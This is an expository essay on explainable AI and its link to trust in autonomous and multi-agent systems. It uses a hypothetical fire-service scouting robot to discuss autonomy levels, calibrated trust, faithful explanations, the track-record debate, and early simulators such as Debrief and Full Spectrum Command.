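# Trust in autonomous and multi-agent systems as a reason for explainable AI

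## Autonomous agents, trust and explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on AI systems whose decisions and actions people can understand. People want explanations from machines for several reasons, such as finding faults or meeting legal duties. In work on robots and other machines that act for themselves, trust is one of the most common reasons. Researchers claim that people will not, or should not, hand decisions to a machine that cannot explain what it does. The demand for explanations goes back at least to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which gave specialist advice, for example on diagnosing infections. In making the claim about trust, researchers use the everyday words "trust", "autonomy" and "explanation" in technical senses, which sometimes differ from one researcher to another.

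Suppose an earthquake has damaged an office block, and workers may still be inside. The fire officer in charge sends in a robot with a camera and a gas sensor. The robot reports that the building is safe to enter, and the officer has to decide whether to send in a crew.

### Agents, autonomy and delegation

The robot is an agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. The perceiving and acting parts of this definition come from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also starts from the textbook's definition. Goals matter for explanation because a person who asks why an agent did something usually wants to know what it was trying to achieve.

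Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. It comes in degrees. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) treats as the origin of such scales, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues use five levels and define each by the role that remains for the user. Applied to the scouting robot, they look roughly like this:

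| Level | The user's role | The scouting robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The officer steers. The robot offers help, such as a closer look at a crack, when she asks for it. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The officer and the robot divide the rooms between them, and she can take the controls at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The robot plans and runs the search and asks her advice, for example on which stairwell matters most. |
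| 4 | Approver | The robot works alone and contacts her when something blocks it or before a risky step, such as forcing a door. |
| 5 | Observer | The robot searches and delivers its verdict. She can only monitor it. |

The same machine could run at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. In their view, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised.

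The level of autonomy also changes how much there is to explain. An officer who steered the robot already knows why it skipped the basement, but one who only watched has just a verdict and perhaps some video. Alonso and De La Puente's review of shared human-robot control likewise concluded that explainability should vary with a system's level of autonomy, according to *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2020).

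When the officer sends the robot in, she delegates. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on someone's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also requires a transfer of responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. The first definition fits the robot better, because the officer can give it authority to search the building but would still have to answer to an inquiry if a floor collapsed under the crew.

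The officer could instead send three robots: a drone to inspect the roof and upper floors, the tracked robot to measure gas, and a third to coordinate the other two and merge their findings into one verdict. They would form a multi-agent system, in which the agents' results depend on one another's actions, whether they cooperate (as here) or compete. Delegation can then run in a chain, since an agent may pass part of its authority to another. Here, the officer instructs the coordinator, which instructs the drone. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets out this kind of delegation for software agents, with an optional limit on the chain's length.

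Groups of agents also produce results that nobody programmed, which Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) call emergent behaviour in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*. For example, each robot might follow a sensible rule to stay out of any area that another robot has claimed. If the drone and the tracked robot each treat the east stairwell as claimed by the other, no robot searches it, even though neither has malfunctioned, and the verdict may still be "safe".

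### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when they stand to lose something if it fails. This definition derives from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) called the 1995 definition the most widely used, but they preferred to treat trust as an attitude. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

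Both versions require something to be at stake. If the crew will stay outside whatever the robot reports, the officer's good opinion of it is not yet trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes the person's perception of risk a formal condition for trust. On this view, a good deal of research has a problem, because an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness.

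Reliance is the person's action, in this case sending in the crew. Trust makes reliance more likely, but either can occur without the other. The officer might have little faith in the robot and still act on its report because someone is shouting from the second floor and she has no other information. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. So a study that counts how often people accept a machine's advice measures reliance, and any conclusion about trust requires a further argument.

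Trustworthiness is a system's actual fitness to be depended on, whatever anyone believes about it. Jacovi and colleagues add that a system is always trustworthy for something in particular, which they call a contract. A robot may be excellent at detecting gas but poor at judging whether a cracked column will hold, so the word "safe" would be accurate for the first contract but not the second.

Calibrated trust, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) calls appropriate trust, is high where a system performs well and low where it performs badly. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of what the system can do.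 In their example, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Overtrust leads to misuse, which is relying on automation where it is unfit, and undertrust leads to disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped.

A person's trust can be about right on average and still be wrong in particular cases. Suppose the robot's verdicts are right for 95 of every 100 concrete buildings but only 55 of every 100 brick ones, and the officer meets both kinds equally often. If she expects it to be right three times in four wherever she sends it, her overall estimate is correct, but she overtrusts it in every brick building and undertrusts it in every concrete one. Lee and See call this poor resolution. A way to tell the good cases from the bad would help her. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a model to be correct amounts to having access to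 the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

They also call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring a person's trust, changing the system's real ability, and measuring the trust again. If the officer trusts the robot because it draws an attractive three-dimensional map, the officer will trust a less capable robot just as much if it draws the same map, so the trust is unwarranted. Unwarranted trust may still happen to match the robot's ability, which is why *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust.

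Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. A person can understand the system's reasoning and find that it matches their own idea of good reasoning, or can see convincing evidence of how the system behaves, such as a long record of correct results. The officer might reasonably trust a robot that has been right in two hundred realistic drills, even if it has never explained anything. Explanation is therefore only one route to trust, and it can also justify less trust. If an explanation reveals that the robot never entered the basement, the officer should have less confidence in its report of "safe".

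### Explaining an output and explaining an action

The robot's image classifier labelled a crack in a photograph as superficial. Data-driven XAI, which explains how a learned model turned its input into an output, addresses why the classifier produced that label. A typical explanation highlights the part of the photograph that most affected the label.

Why the robot turned back on the stairs is a different sort of question. The answer might involve a goal (to cover the upper floors before the battery ran out), something the robot had recorded about the building (that the basement was flooded), or another agent (that the drone had already claimed the floor). *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2017) introduced the term explainable agency for an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. In their 2019 literature review, Anjomshoae,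 Najjar and colleagues call this goal-driven XAI and distinguish it from data-driven XAI. In the full version that Sado and colleagues describe, a robot is debriefed after its mission and reports what it did, which alternatives it considered, where events departed from its plan and how it adapted.

An agent's actions often depend on what a learned model detected, so explaining the actions can require explaining the model's output too. If a robot turned back because its classifier mistook a shadow for a hole, a complete explanation covers both the classifier's mistake and the robot's reasons for turning back. *Using Perceptual and Cognitive Explanations for Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance* (Neerincx, van der Waa and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework for human-agent teams with one level for what the agent perceived and another for its beliefs and goals.

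Actions also need explaining because users may otherwise misread them. Anjomshoae and colleagues point out that humans attribute beliefs and intentions to robots much as they do to each other, so a user who gets no explanation makes one up. The officer sees the robot reverse out of a corridor and concludes that it found gas, when in fact it had lost its radio signal.

How hard it is to give the real reason for an agent's action depends on how the agent works. Some agents store their goals and beliefs as explicit symbols. The best-known design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, and a program can search its log for the goal and belief behind a given action. Learned behaviour is harder to explain. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation,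 to collect more reward. Modern policies are often deep neural networks, which consist of a very large number of numerical weights, none of which stands for a concept such as "basement" or "low battery". Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, note that people cannot understand such networks without a separate explanation tool.

### What makes an explanation a good one

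Miller (2018) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences for *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of an alternative, which he calls the foil. An explanation that answers this kind of question is called contrastive. If the robot had declared the building unsafe, someone might ask why it chose "unsafe" rather than "safe", and the answer would be the cracked column. Someone else might ask why it chose "unsafe" rather than "undetermined", and the answer would be that the robot got close enough to measure the crack. Both answers would be true, but neither would help the person who had asked the other question.

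Miller also found that people seldom want the complete cause of an event. They expect one or two causes, selected from a list that could be almost endless. This selection makes an explanation usable, but it can also make it misleading.

A faithful explanation reports what produced the behaviour. Rosenfeld and Richardson define faithfulness as the degree to which the logic in the explanation resembles the logic of the algorithm. They contrast it with justification, which argues that a decision was correct without necessarily reflecting how the system made it. The robot in the corridor backed out because it lost its signal. If its software instead reports that "the floor ahead looked unstable", the explanation is unfaithful even if the claim about the floor is true, and it leads the officer to call for a structural engineer when she needs a radio relay.

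Faithfulness alone is not enough either. A complete printout of sensor readings and network weights would be faithful, but a pedestrian could not use it. Rosenfeld and Richardson therefore reserve "transparent" for explanations that are both faithful and readily understandable to the recipient. Other researchers use "transparency" more loosely, or prefer "legibility" or "predictability" for related ideas.

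### From the machine to the person who asks

Neerincx and colleagues distinguish three phases of explanation: generation, communication and reception. In generation, the system works out the reasons for an action. Communication determines which of those reasons to present and in what form, such as a spoken sentence, a marked map or a coloured light. Reception is how well the person understands the explanation.

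Each phase can fail even if the others succeed. The robot's software might correctly establish that it found no hazard in the basement only because it never went there. The shortened message then reads "basement: no hazard found", and the officer takes this to mean that the basement is safe.

Reception is the hardest phase to judge from outside. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats explanation as a social process in which the recipient decides whether an explanation is sufficient. But a satisfied recipient may not have understood much, so satisfaction and understanding need to be measured separately. Hase and Bansal, whose work Sado and colleagues report, tested whether explanations helped people predict what a system would do next, and found that the explanations people considered good were not the same as the ones that helped.

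What counts as a sufficient explanation also depends on who is asking. Rosenfeld and Richardson separate regular users, expert users and outside parties, and the scouting robot example suggests a slightly finer division. The developer wants to find a fault and can read raw reasoning traces, the earliest form of agent explanation. The operator, here the fire officer, wants to know whether to rely on the robot's verdict now and has perhaps ten seconds to listen. The affected person is the firefighter who walks in, or the worker trapped in the unsearched basement. Neither chose the robot, and they may fear different errors than the officer does. Jacovi and colleagues observe the same split in lending, where the loan officer risks a default and the applicant risks an undeserved refusal.

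The investigator arrives after an accident, with plenty of time and a strong need for faithful explanations. The robot's verdict poses no risk to the investigator, so by Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trust, the investigator is assessing trustworthiness rather than trusting the robot. This is hard with the team of three robots. The coordinator gave the verdict "safe", but the stairwell went unsearched because of a rule the other two were both following, and no single robot's log contains the whole reason.

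## The argument that autonomy requires explanation

Many researchers doubt that people will trust autonomous machines in general on the basis of their track record, even though a long record of successful drills could justify the fire officer's trust in her robot. In their 2017 paper on explainable agency, Langley, Meadows and colleagues wrote that agents must be able to explain themselves "before they will be trusted by humans". The paper is only two pages long and mostly about how to build such agents, so readers have to piece together the full case for the claim from this paper and a few others.

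### From delegation to explanation

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Delegation multiplies the decisions that nobody checks. Langley and colleagues have in mind an agent that receives instructions, works with little or no interaction and accounts for itself afterwards. Approving each step may not involve much checking either: users of Claude Code, a programming agent, reject 39% of the plans it submits but only 3% of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).
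2. Learned policies are opaque. Engineers now routinely use machine learning to give agents their skills, and in the words of Langley and colleagues the common techniques "produce opaque content whose behavior is difficult to interpret".
3. People who see the behaviour without the reasons imagine motives for the machine. A passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn will have a guess ready, and so will a commander whose robot drops a high-priority goal for another one. Miller adds, citing de Graaf and Malle, that people will expect explanations in the same terms they use for human behaviour.
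4. People will not use what they do not understand, or they will misuse it. Miller traces the revival of explainable AI to evidence that many applications have found few users because of ethical concerns and a lack of trust. A commander who guesses too generously about the robot's motives makes the opposite mistake and sends it on missions it will botch.
5. An explanation supplies the missing understanding, so people's trust comes to fit the machine.

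Step 4 is hard to test because it covers two opposite kinds of behaviour. If people avoid an unexplained robot, a defender of the argument can call that disuse, and if they readily adopt it, the defender can call that misuse. Any number of users would therefore fit the argument. To test the step, a researcher has to compare how people use the robot with how well it performs.

The conclusion also comes in two versions. Langley and colleagues predict that people will insist on explanations. This looks doubtful as a universal claim, since passengers ride in lifts and fly on autopilot without asking for reasons. Other researchers recommend that people not depend on agents that cannot explain themselves, which could be right even if every passenger ignored the advice. DARPA's version is closer to the recommendation because its goal is appropriate trust.

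The argument depends mostly on step 5. Miller calls this step the "running hypothesis" that users of more transparent or explainable systems will be better able to understand them and will therefore trust them. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) calls a similar assumption the Explainability-Trust hypothesis, and quotes a dozen papers that assert it more or less outright and five that are more careful, mostly because they speak of an appropriate level of trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) reports that many papers in another sample also assumed that explainability would "build trust". Where those papers had experimental results, the results did not make clear when explanations contribute to trust, or which kinds help which people.

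Some experiments have found that explanations leave trust unchanged or even lower it. This does not surprise Kästner and colleagues, since someone who already trusts a system completely has no trust left to gain, and someone who cannot follow the explanation has no reason to change her mind. A good explanation may also expose a fault, and then trust ought to fall. So a drop in trust counts against the simpler claim that explanations raise trust, but not against step 5 as stated above. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) argues that experimental researchers who link explanation to more trust focus on how it can show that a system is right and neglect how it can show that a system is wrong.

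### What an explanation is worth: an illustration

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. A fire service has 100 damaged buildings to search. For each building, the officer can delegate the search to the robot or leave the robot in the van and send her own crew. Count the crew's search as 0. A success by the robot is worth 1, because it spares the crew a dangerous job, and a failure costs 5. If the robot is right with probability *p*, delegating one search is worth on average

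*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 5.

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. The robot is right on 80 of the 100 missions, so an officer who knows only this figure should leave it in the van. If she delegated all 100 missions, she would gain 80 for the successes and lose 100 for the 20 failures.

Now suppose the robot explains its plan before each mission. For 60 buildings, the plan takes it through every floor, and it gets 58 of these right. For the other 40, it explains that it must skip part of the building because of rubble or a weak battery, and it gets only 22 right. The officer delegates the 60 to the robot and sends her crew to the other 40.

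| What the officer delegates | Successes | Failures | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 missions, robot right on 80 | 80 | 20 | −20 |
| Only the 60 missions with a full plan, same robot | 58 | 2 | 48 |
| All 100 missions, robot improved to 90 right, no explanation | 90 | 10 | 40 |

The explanation helps only by letting her separate the missions with a full plan, where the robot is right about 97% of the time, from the others, where it is right 55% of the time. The break-even point of 83% lies between the two. The robot itself is no better, and would still fail on 20 of the 100 missions if she sent it on all of them. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* likewise says that a user's ability to judge an agent can improve how the agent is used, but not the agent itself. Without an explanation, the robot would have to be right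 on more than 91 missions in 100 to do as well.

Raising the officer's trust across the board has the opposite effect. If a friendly voice or an attractive display persuades her to delegate everything, her result falls from 0 to −20. On a questionnaire, the display would look like a success because she trusts the robot more than before.

The value of the explanation depends on how much is lost when the robot fails. If each failure meant a loss of only 1, delegation would be worthwhile whenever the robot was right more than half the time. Both kinds of mission meet that condition, so the officer should send the robot on all of them, for a total of 60. Holding back the 40 doubtful missions would give her only 56. If each failure meant a loss of more than 29, she should not delegate even the 60 good missions. The explanation changes her best decision only when the loss per failure is between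 about 1.2 and 29. This fits Rosenfeld and Richardson's view that the need for explanation varies by system, from not helpful through beneficial to critical.

The example doesn't show that the officer needs an explanation, because any other way of sorting the missions would serve equally well. Jacovi and colleagues note that calibrated probabilities, which are confidence scores that match how often a model is right, can separate its good cases from its bad ones just as an explanation can. If the robot reported only "97% sure" or "55% sure", and those scores had proved accurate on past missions, the officer would make the same decisions and still collect 48, without knowing why the robot was less sure about some buildings.

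### Whether a good record is enough

If scores and records are enough to show which systems to trust, perhaps nobody needs explanations. Baron (2025) defends a view of this kind in *Trust, Explainability and AI*. According to Robertson's (2025) summary in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis, which means roughly enough evidence from past performance.

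The best-known examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Patients had good reason to take these drugs, because the drugs worked. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because their theory of how breast cancer recurs implied that removing more tissue would help. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Someone who takes these cases seriously will want to see careful tests before hearing any explanation, and will regard a general preference for explainable but less accurate machines as dangerous to patients.

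The fire service's numbers partly support this. An unexplained robot that was right on 95 missions would yield 70, well above the officer's 48 with the explained robot. Explanation can make up for a modest shortfall in reliability, but a large enough gain in reliability outweighs the benefit of explanation.

Philosophers have not settled the question. Fan replied to Baron in the 2025 article *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson, Fan claims that opacity makes AI systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

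The most practical reply to Baron is that a record is good evidence about the next mission only if that mission resembles the earlier ones. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust in a system's observed behaviour is essentially trust in the evaluation scheme, and that an evaluation deserves trust only if its cases match those the user will face later. Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trial, but the drug is the same chemical each time and the doctor chooses who takes it. An autonomous robot, however, picks its own route through buildings that no tester has seen. If it has completed 200 successful drills in office blocks and the officer now wants to send it into a hospital, the drills provide little evidence of how it will treat oxygen cylinders, but an explanation of its plan might show that it has misclassified them as furniture.

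This reply also has limits. A robot that misjudges a hospital may also explain its plan there confusingly, and the fire service could address many of the worries by running drills in hospitals. But nobody can test everything in advance, and an agent with more freedom will encounter more untested situations. Similarly, Blackman's review of the debate about medical AI finds a compelling case against autonomous black-box algorithms, but not against every medical AI technology that lacks explainability.

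A different difficulty is that the officer still has to answer for any accident to her crew. The robot's record would be a good defence of the decision to buy it, but a weaker defence of her decision to accept its assessment of this building, because the families will want to know what she knew on the day. Cheon (2025) argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that the people affected by a decision need explanation for warranted trust, and that the decision-maker needs it for her own autonomy. Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. On that view, a fire service could still justify an opaque robot that was much safer than any explainable one, but it would owe people an argument for the choice.

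Records of success also leave out what an agent was willing to do to succeed. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, imagines a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and drives on a pavement, but takes care not to hit anyone. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger and that this mattered more than the traffic laws. Someone who looked only at the outcome could not tell him apart from a reckless driver who got lucky. Langley wants machines to be able to defend their actions in the same way. He uses the term "justified agency" for following society's norms and explaining one's actions in terms of them. He suspects that an agent needs no further machinery for this once it can explain itself and follow norms, but he presents this as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

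Some of the responsibility could rest with people instead of the machine. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) suggests that researchers should try to make the whole social and technical setting of an AI system trustworthy, not just the system itself. In the fire service, this might mean that an independent inspector certifies the robot and the manufacturer accepts liability for its mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues similarly accept that non-experts can gain warranted trust through an expert's opinion. The officer could then answer for a decision without understanding the robot herself, much as she answers for breathing equipment that someone else has tested. But the inspector would still need some way to examine the robot, which might include explanations of its behaviour.

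### Explanations that persuade without informing

Suppose the robot explains its plan equally fluently for all 100 buildings. The officer finds every explanation convincing, delegates everything and ends up at −20, so she would have done better with no explanations. This objection is in some ways more damaging to the argument than Baron's because, if it is correct, people do respond to explanations and the response does harm.

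Expertise may not protect a user from unwarranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics, trusted the models they examined more than was warranted. They also cite a case from Ghassemi and colleagues where an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy. A developer who wants customers has an incentive to produce explanations that increase confidence in this way. Langley writes that agents must communicate their decisions "in ways that convince us they actually share our aims", which would allow such explanations, since an agent could convince us without sharing our aims.

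Langley closes much of the opening later in the same paper, where he rejects plausible rationalisations after the fact and accepts only explanations that give real insight into why the agent acted. He concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice", and that designers should build agents whose decisions are transparent from the start, for example with explicit goals and plans. This would protect the officer, but it also changes the argument considerably. By Langley's standard, the opacity of a learned policy can't be fixed, and a robot that has such a policy must be replaced, whereas Step 2 seemed to imply that explanation would fix the opacity.

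*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that post hoc explanations can be useful even though critics fault them for not replicating what the system did. These explanations come from a separate method that examines a black-box system from outside and approximates its reasoning. The article argues that an approximation can still give users a better working understanding of the system, make a team of clinician and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

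The officer's case shows how this could be true. An incomplete account of the robot's reasons can help her if it looks noticeably worse before missions that are likely to fail. Before buying the robot, a service could test for this by comparing how convincing officers find its explanations on missions that later succeeded and on missions that later failed. If there is no difference, the explanations don't help officers tell which missions are likely to fail, however much they like the explanations.

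Holding manufacturers responsible for false explanations also gives some protection here, though it works slowly. An investigator can compare a recorded explanation with the logs. If the robot reported a plan to search every floor and the logs show that its software never scheduled the top two, the explanation was false and the manufacturer can be held accountable. The investigator has less to check if the robot gave only a verdict. This does not help a crew that has already gone in, and it works only if the logs are independent of whatever produced the explanation.

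### Aiming at trustworthiness

Given how easily trust goes wrong, Kästner and colleagues propose that engineers should stop treating it as the main target and aim at trustworthiness. They define a system as trustworthy to a particular person in a particular context if it meets two conditions:

- The system works properly in that context.
- The person would be justified in believing that it works properly, if she came to believe it.

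"Works properly" is deliberately vague and can include requirements that nobody wrote down, such as fairness in a hiring system. The second condition makes trustworthiness depend on the person. In their example, a new cancer-detection system might be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to his friend, an oncologist who has no insight into it.

They give practical and moral reasons for trying to build sound systems instead of trying to win users' trust. Designers have a fair amount of control over whether a system works, but little over a user's temperament, her friends' opinions or her past experience with other machines. A court that uses a racist risk-assessment system will do harm whether or not the judge trusts it, while a sound system will do less harm than an unsound one even if nobody likes it. They also expect trust in a sound system to last longer, because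 the system is less likely to disappoint people.

An accurate explanation can help meet the second condition by helping someone understand a system, and so justify believing that it works, even if she never does believe it. Kästner and colleagues stress that this is a theoretical claim about justification, not a prediction about how people will feel, so experiments in which trust fails to rise do not refute it.

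The point is also fairly easy to establish, because the definition of "trustworthy" already includes the user's justification. A long test record would also satisfy the second condition, so the definition shows that explanation can contribute to trustworthiness but not that autonomy requires it. Jacovi and colleagues restate the purpose of explainable AI to cover making a system more trustworthy, increasing trust in a trustworthy system and increasing distrust in an untrustworthy one. Each of these aims must refer to an explicit contract, so "the officer trusts the robot" would not count as a result until someone had specified what she trusts it to do.

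Neither proposal makes explanation redundant, because somebody has to make the system trustworthy and keep it that way. A developer can learn from a failure count that the robot went wrong in 20 buildings, but to repair it she has to know why. Rich Caruana and colleagues described, for example, a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

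Defenders of black boxes can answer that the network was correct about death rates under existing care, and that the error would have been to use it for a question on which nobody had tested it. That seems right, but the network's overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. Someone had to learn how the network handled asthma before anyone could see which further test to run.

Even if the officer has a sound robot and faithful explanations, trust may not be the right word for what she has. IZEW, the ethics centre of the University of Tübingen, points out that transparency reduces uncertainty and so the need for trust. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that explanation cannot remove that need altogether. It models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and concludes that explanation has limits even under complete knowledge, perfect communication and aligned incentives.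 Explainers who know more may find it harder to explain their insights.

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, describe how explanation and trust can grow together. They draw on a view of trust as "anti-monitoring", in which trusting a system involves relying on it without monitoring it, and they link the justification for trusting an AI to the need to monitor it during use. On their account, an explanation fosters trust when it justifies monitoring the AI less. The officer can send the robot into the 60 buildings with a full plan and give her attention to the other 40, although two of the 60 searches will still go wrong and she cannot tell in advance which two.

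## Training simulators whose characters explain their actions

Some of the earliest agents that could explain their actions were characters in military training simulations. A trainee risks very little by misjudging a simulated pilot, so if trust requires something to be at stake, it was hardly a reason for these characters to explain themselves. The explanations were meant to help trainees learn from the exercise and to help developers check that the characters behaved as real pilots and soldiers would.

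### Debrief and the simulated pilot

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) described Debrief, a program that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. Earlier programs often explained their conclusions by listing the rules they had applied. Johnson thought such lists contained too much detail about the software and too little about the reasons behind it. His simulated pilot applied rules more than 6,000 times in a typical mission.

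In his example, the pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on the radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot shoots it down. Afterwards the user reads a summary of the mission, selects a statement such as "I started using my weapons" and asks why. Debrief finds the answer like this:

1. During the mission, it records each important decision, together with whatever has changed in the pilot's memory since the previous one.
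2. When the user asks about a decision, it rebuilds the pilot's memory from that moment. It then runs the pilot's decision-making on the copy, disconnected from the simulator, to check that the same choice comes out.
3. It removes facts from the copy one at a time and runs the decision again. If the pilot now chooses something else, the missing fact was one of the reasons, and the new choice is something the pilot might have done instead.
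4. It stores the results, so that similar decisions need fewer reruns.

To explain the decision to use weapons, Debrief reran it seven times with altered memories. It needed two reruns to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it did. Debrief also reported that in slightly different circumstances the pilot would have flown closer first. When the user asked why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, Debrief cited the electronic identification of the aircraft and the surveillance plane's confirmation. The user chose from fixed types of question, and the program generated the hypothetical situations.

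These explanations are likely to be faithful, because Debrief tests the same decision-making that produced the behaviour. However, Johnson acknowledged that it could miss a reason that depended on something being absent, unless the developers had explicitly recorded the absence. Because Debrief removes one fact at a time, it can also miss reasons when any one of them would have been enough. For example, if either of two warnings would have made the pilot turn away, removing one does not change the decision, so Debrief identifies neither as a reason.

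Johnson tried Debrief with fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve. He reported that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's performance and for "building confidence in it", but gave no figures. The reservists didn't much mind the program's clumsy English, but they kept wanting to question the statements in its explanations, so Johnson added questions about the simulated pilot's beliefs.

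### Full Spectrum Command

Ten years later, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, described an explanation feature in Full Spectrum Command, a computer game for training US Army captains. The University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies had built the game with a commercial game developer. The trainee commands about 120 simulated soldiers in a town, usually against insurgents. She plans the mission, gives further orders while it runs, and then discusses the mission with an instructor in what the Army calls an after-action review.

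The trainee gives orders to platoons, and the software works out what each soldier should do. If she orders a platoon to clear a building, the software assigns one squad to secure the perimeter and the rest to assault it. It divides the assault into floors and then rooms, and assigns positions to individual soldiers. Other software makes them take cover or return fire. As a result, a trainee may not recognise her order in what the soldiers do. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would conclude that their orders made no difference, or would blame the software for failures their own orders had caused.

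During the mission, the explanation feature writes a time-stamped record whenever a soldier fires, a unit forms or changes, or a task begins or changes status. The record of a shot includes the weapon, the range, the chance of a hit and the effect on the target. A mission lasts between 30 minutes and two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of records.

When the review begins, the program reads through the log and marks nine kinds of event on a timeline. Six are deaths and injuries among friendly soldiers, enemy soldiers and civilians. The others are a friendly unit's first contact with the enemy, the start of a platoon's task and its completion. A cluster of marks often indicates an important moment. The trainee can jump to it, watch a replay from above and click on one of her soldiers. A menu then offers five questions about the soldier's platoon:

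- What is its mission?
- What is the status of that mission?
- How is the platoon organised?
- How many soldiers does it have?
- How much ammunition is left?

To answer, the program uses the log to reconstruct the state of every unit and task at that moment and inserts the details into a prewritten English sentence. Suppose the trainee sees a squad idle outside a building and asks about the mission's status. The program finds that the platoon's task is to clear the building, looks up the two subtasks and reports that the 1st Squad is securing the perimeter while the 2nd Squad is waiting to begin its assault.

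She can't find out why the perimeter has to come first, because the software stored the order of the steps but not the reason for it. Van Lent and colleagues considered writing a reason into every task by hand, but thought this would be unwieldy. They preferred to give the software the basic principles of the domain and have an automatic planner derive the soldiers' behaviour from them. The program could then answer "why" questions by retracing the planner's steps, and the explanation would be sure to match the behaviour.

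Early versions also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed these answers, partly to keep trainees' attention on the platoons and partly because the explanations revealed departures from Army doctrine that a trainee watching the soldiers would not have noticed. Removing the answers is defensible in a training tool, since a trainee might otherwise have learned the wrong doctrine. But someone deciding whether to depend on the software would want the information they contained.

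The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003. Of the soldiers who used it, 60% thought it had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none. The results did not cover the explanation feature, so they do not show whether it helped soldiers learn.

*Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) credits van Lent and colleagues with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence", which DARPA later used for a much larger research programme. The trust problem that van Lent and colleagues mentioned came from medicine, where developers of expert systems had found that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. They designed their own explanation feature for captains who needed to understand how a mission had gone wrong.

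### From Full Spectrum Command to OneSAF

The institute next tried to build an explanation system that could work with more than one simulator. Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues describe in *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* how they connected it to the OneSAF Objective System, another military simulation. The user again chose a moment, a soldier and a question, but could now also ask about an individual soldier's task, role or target.

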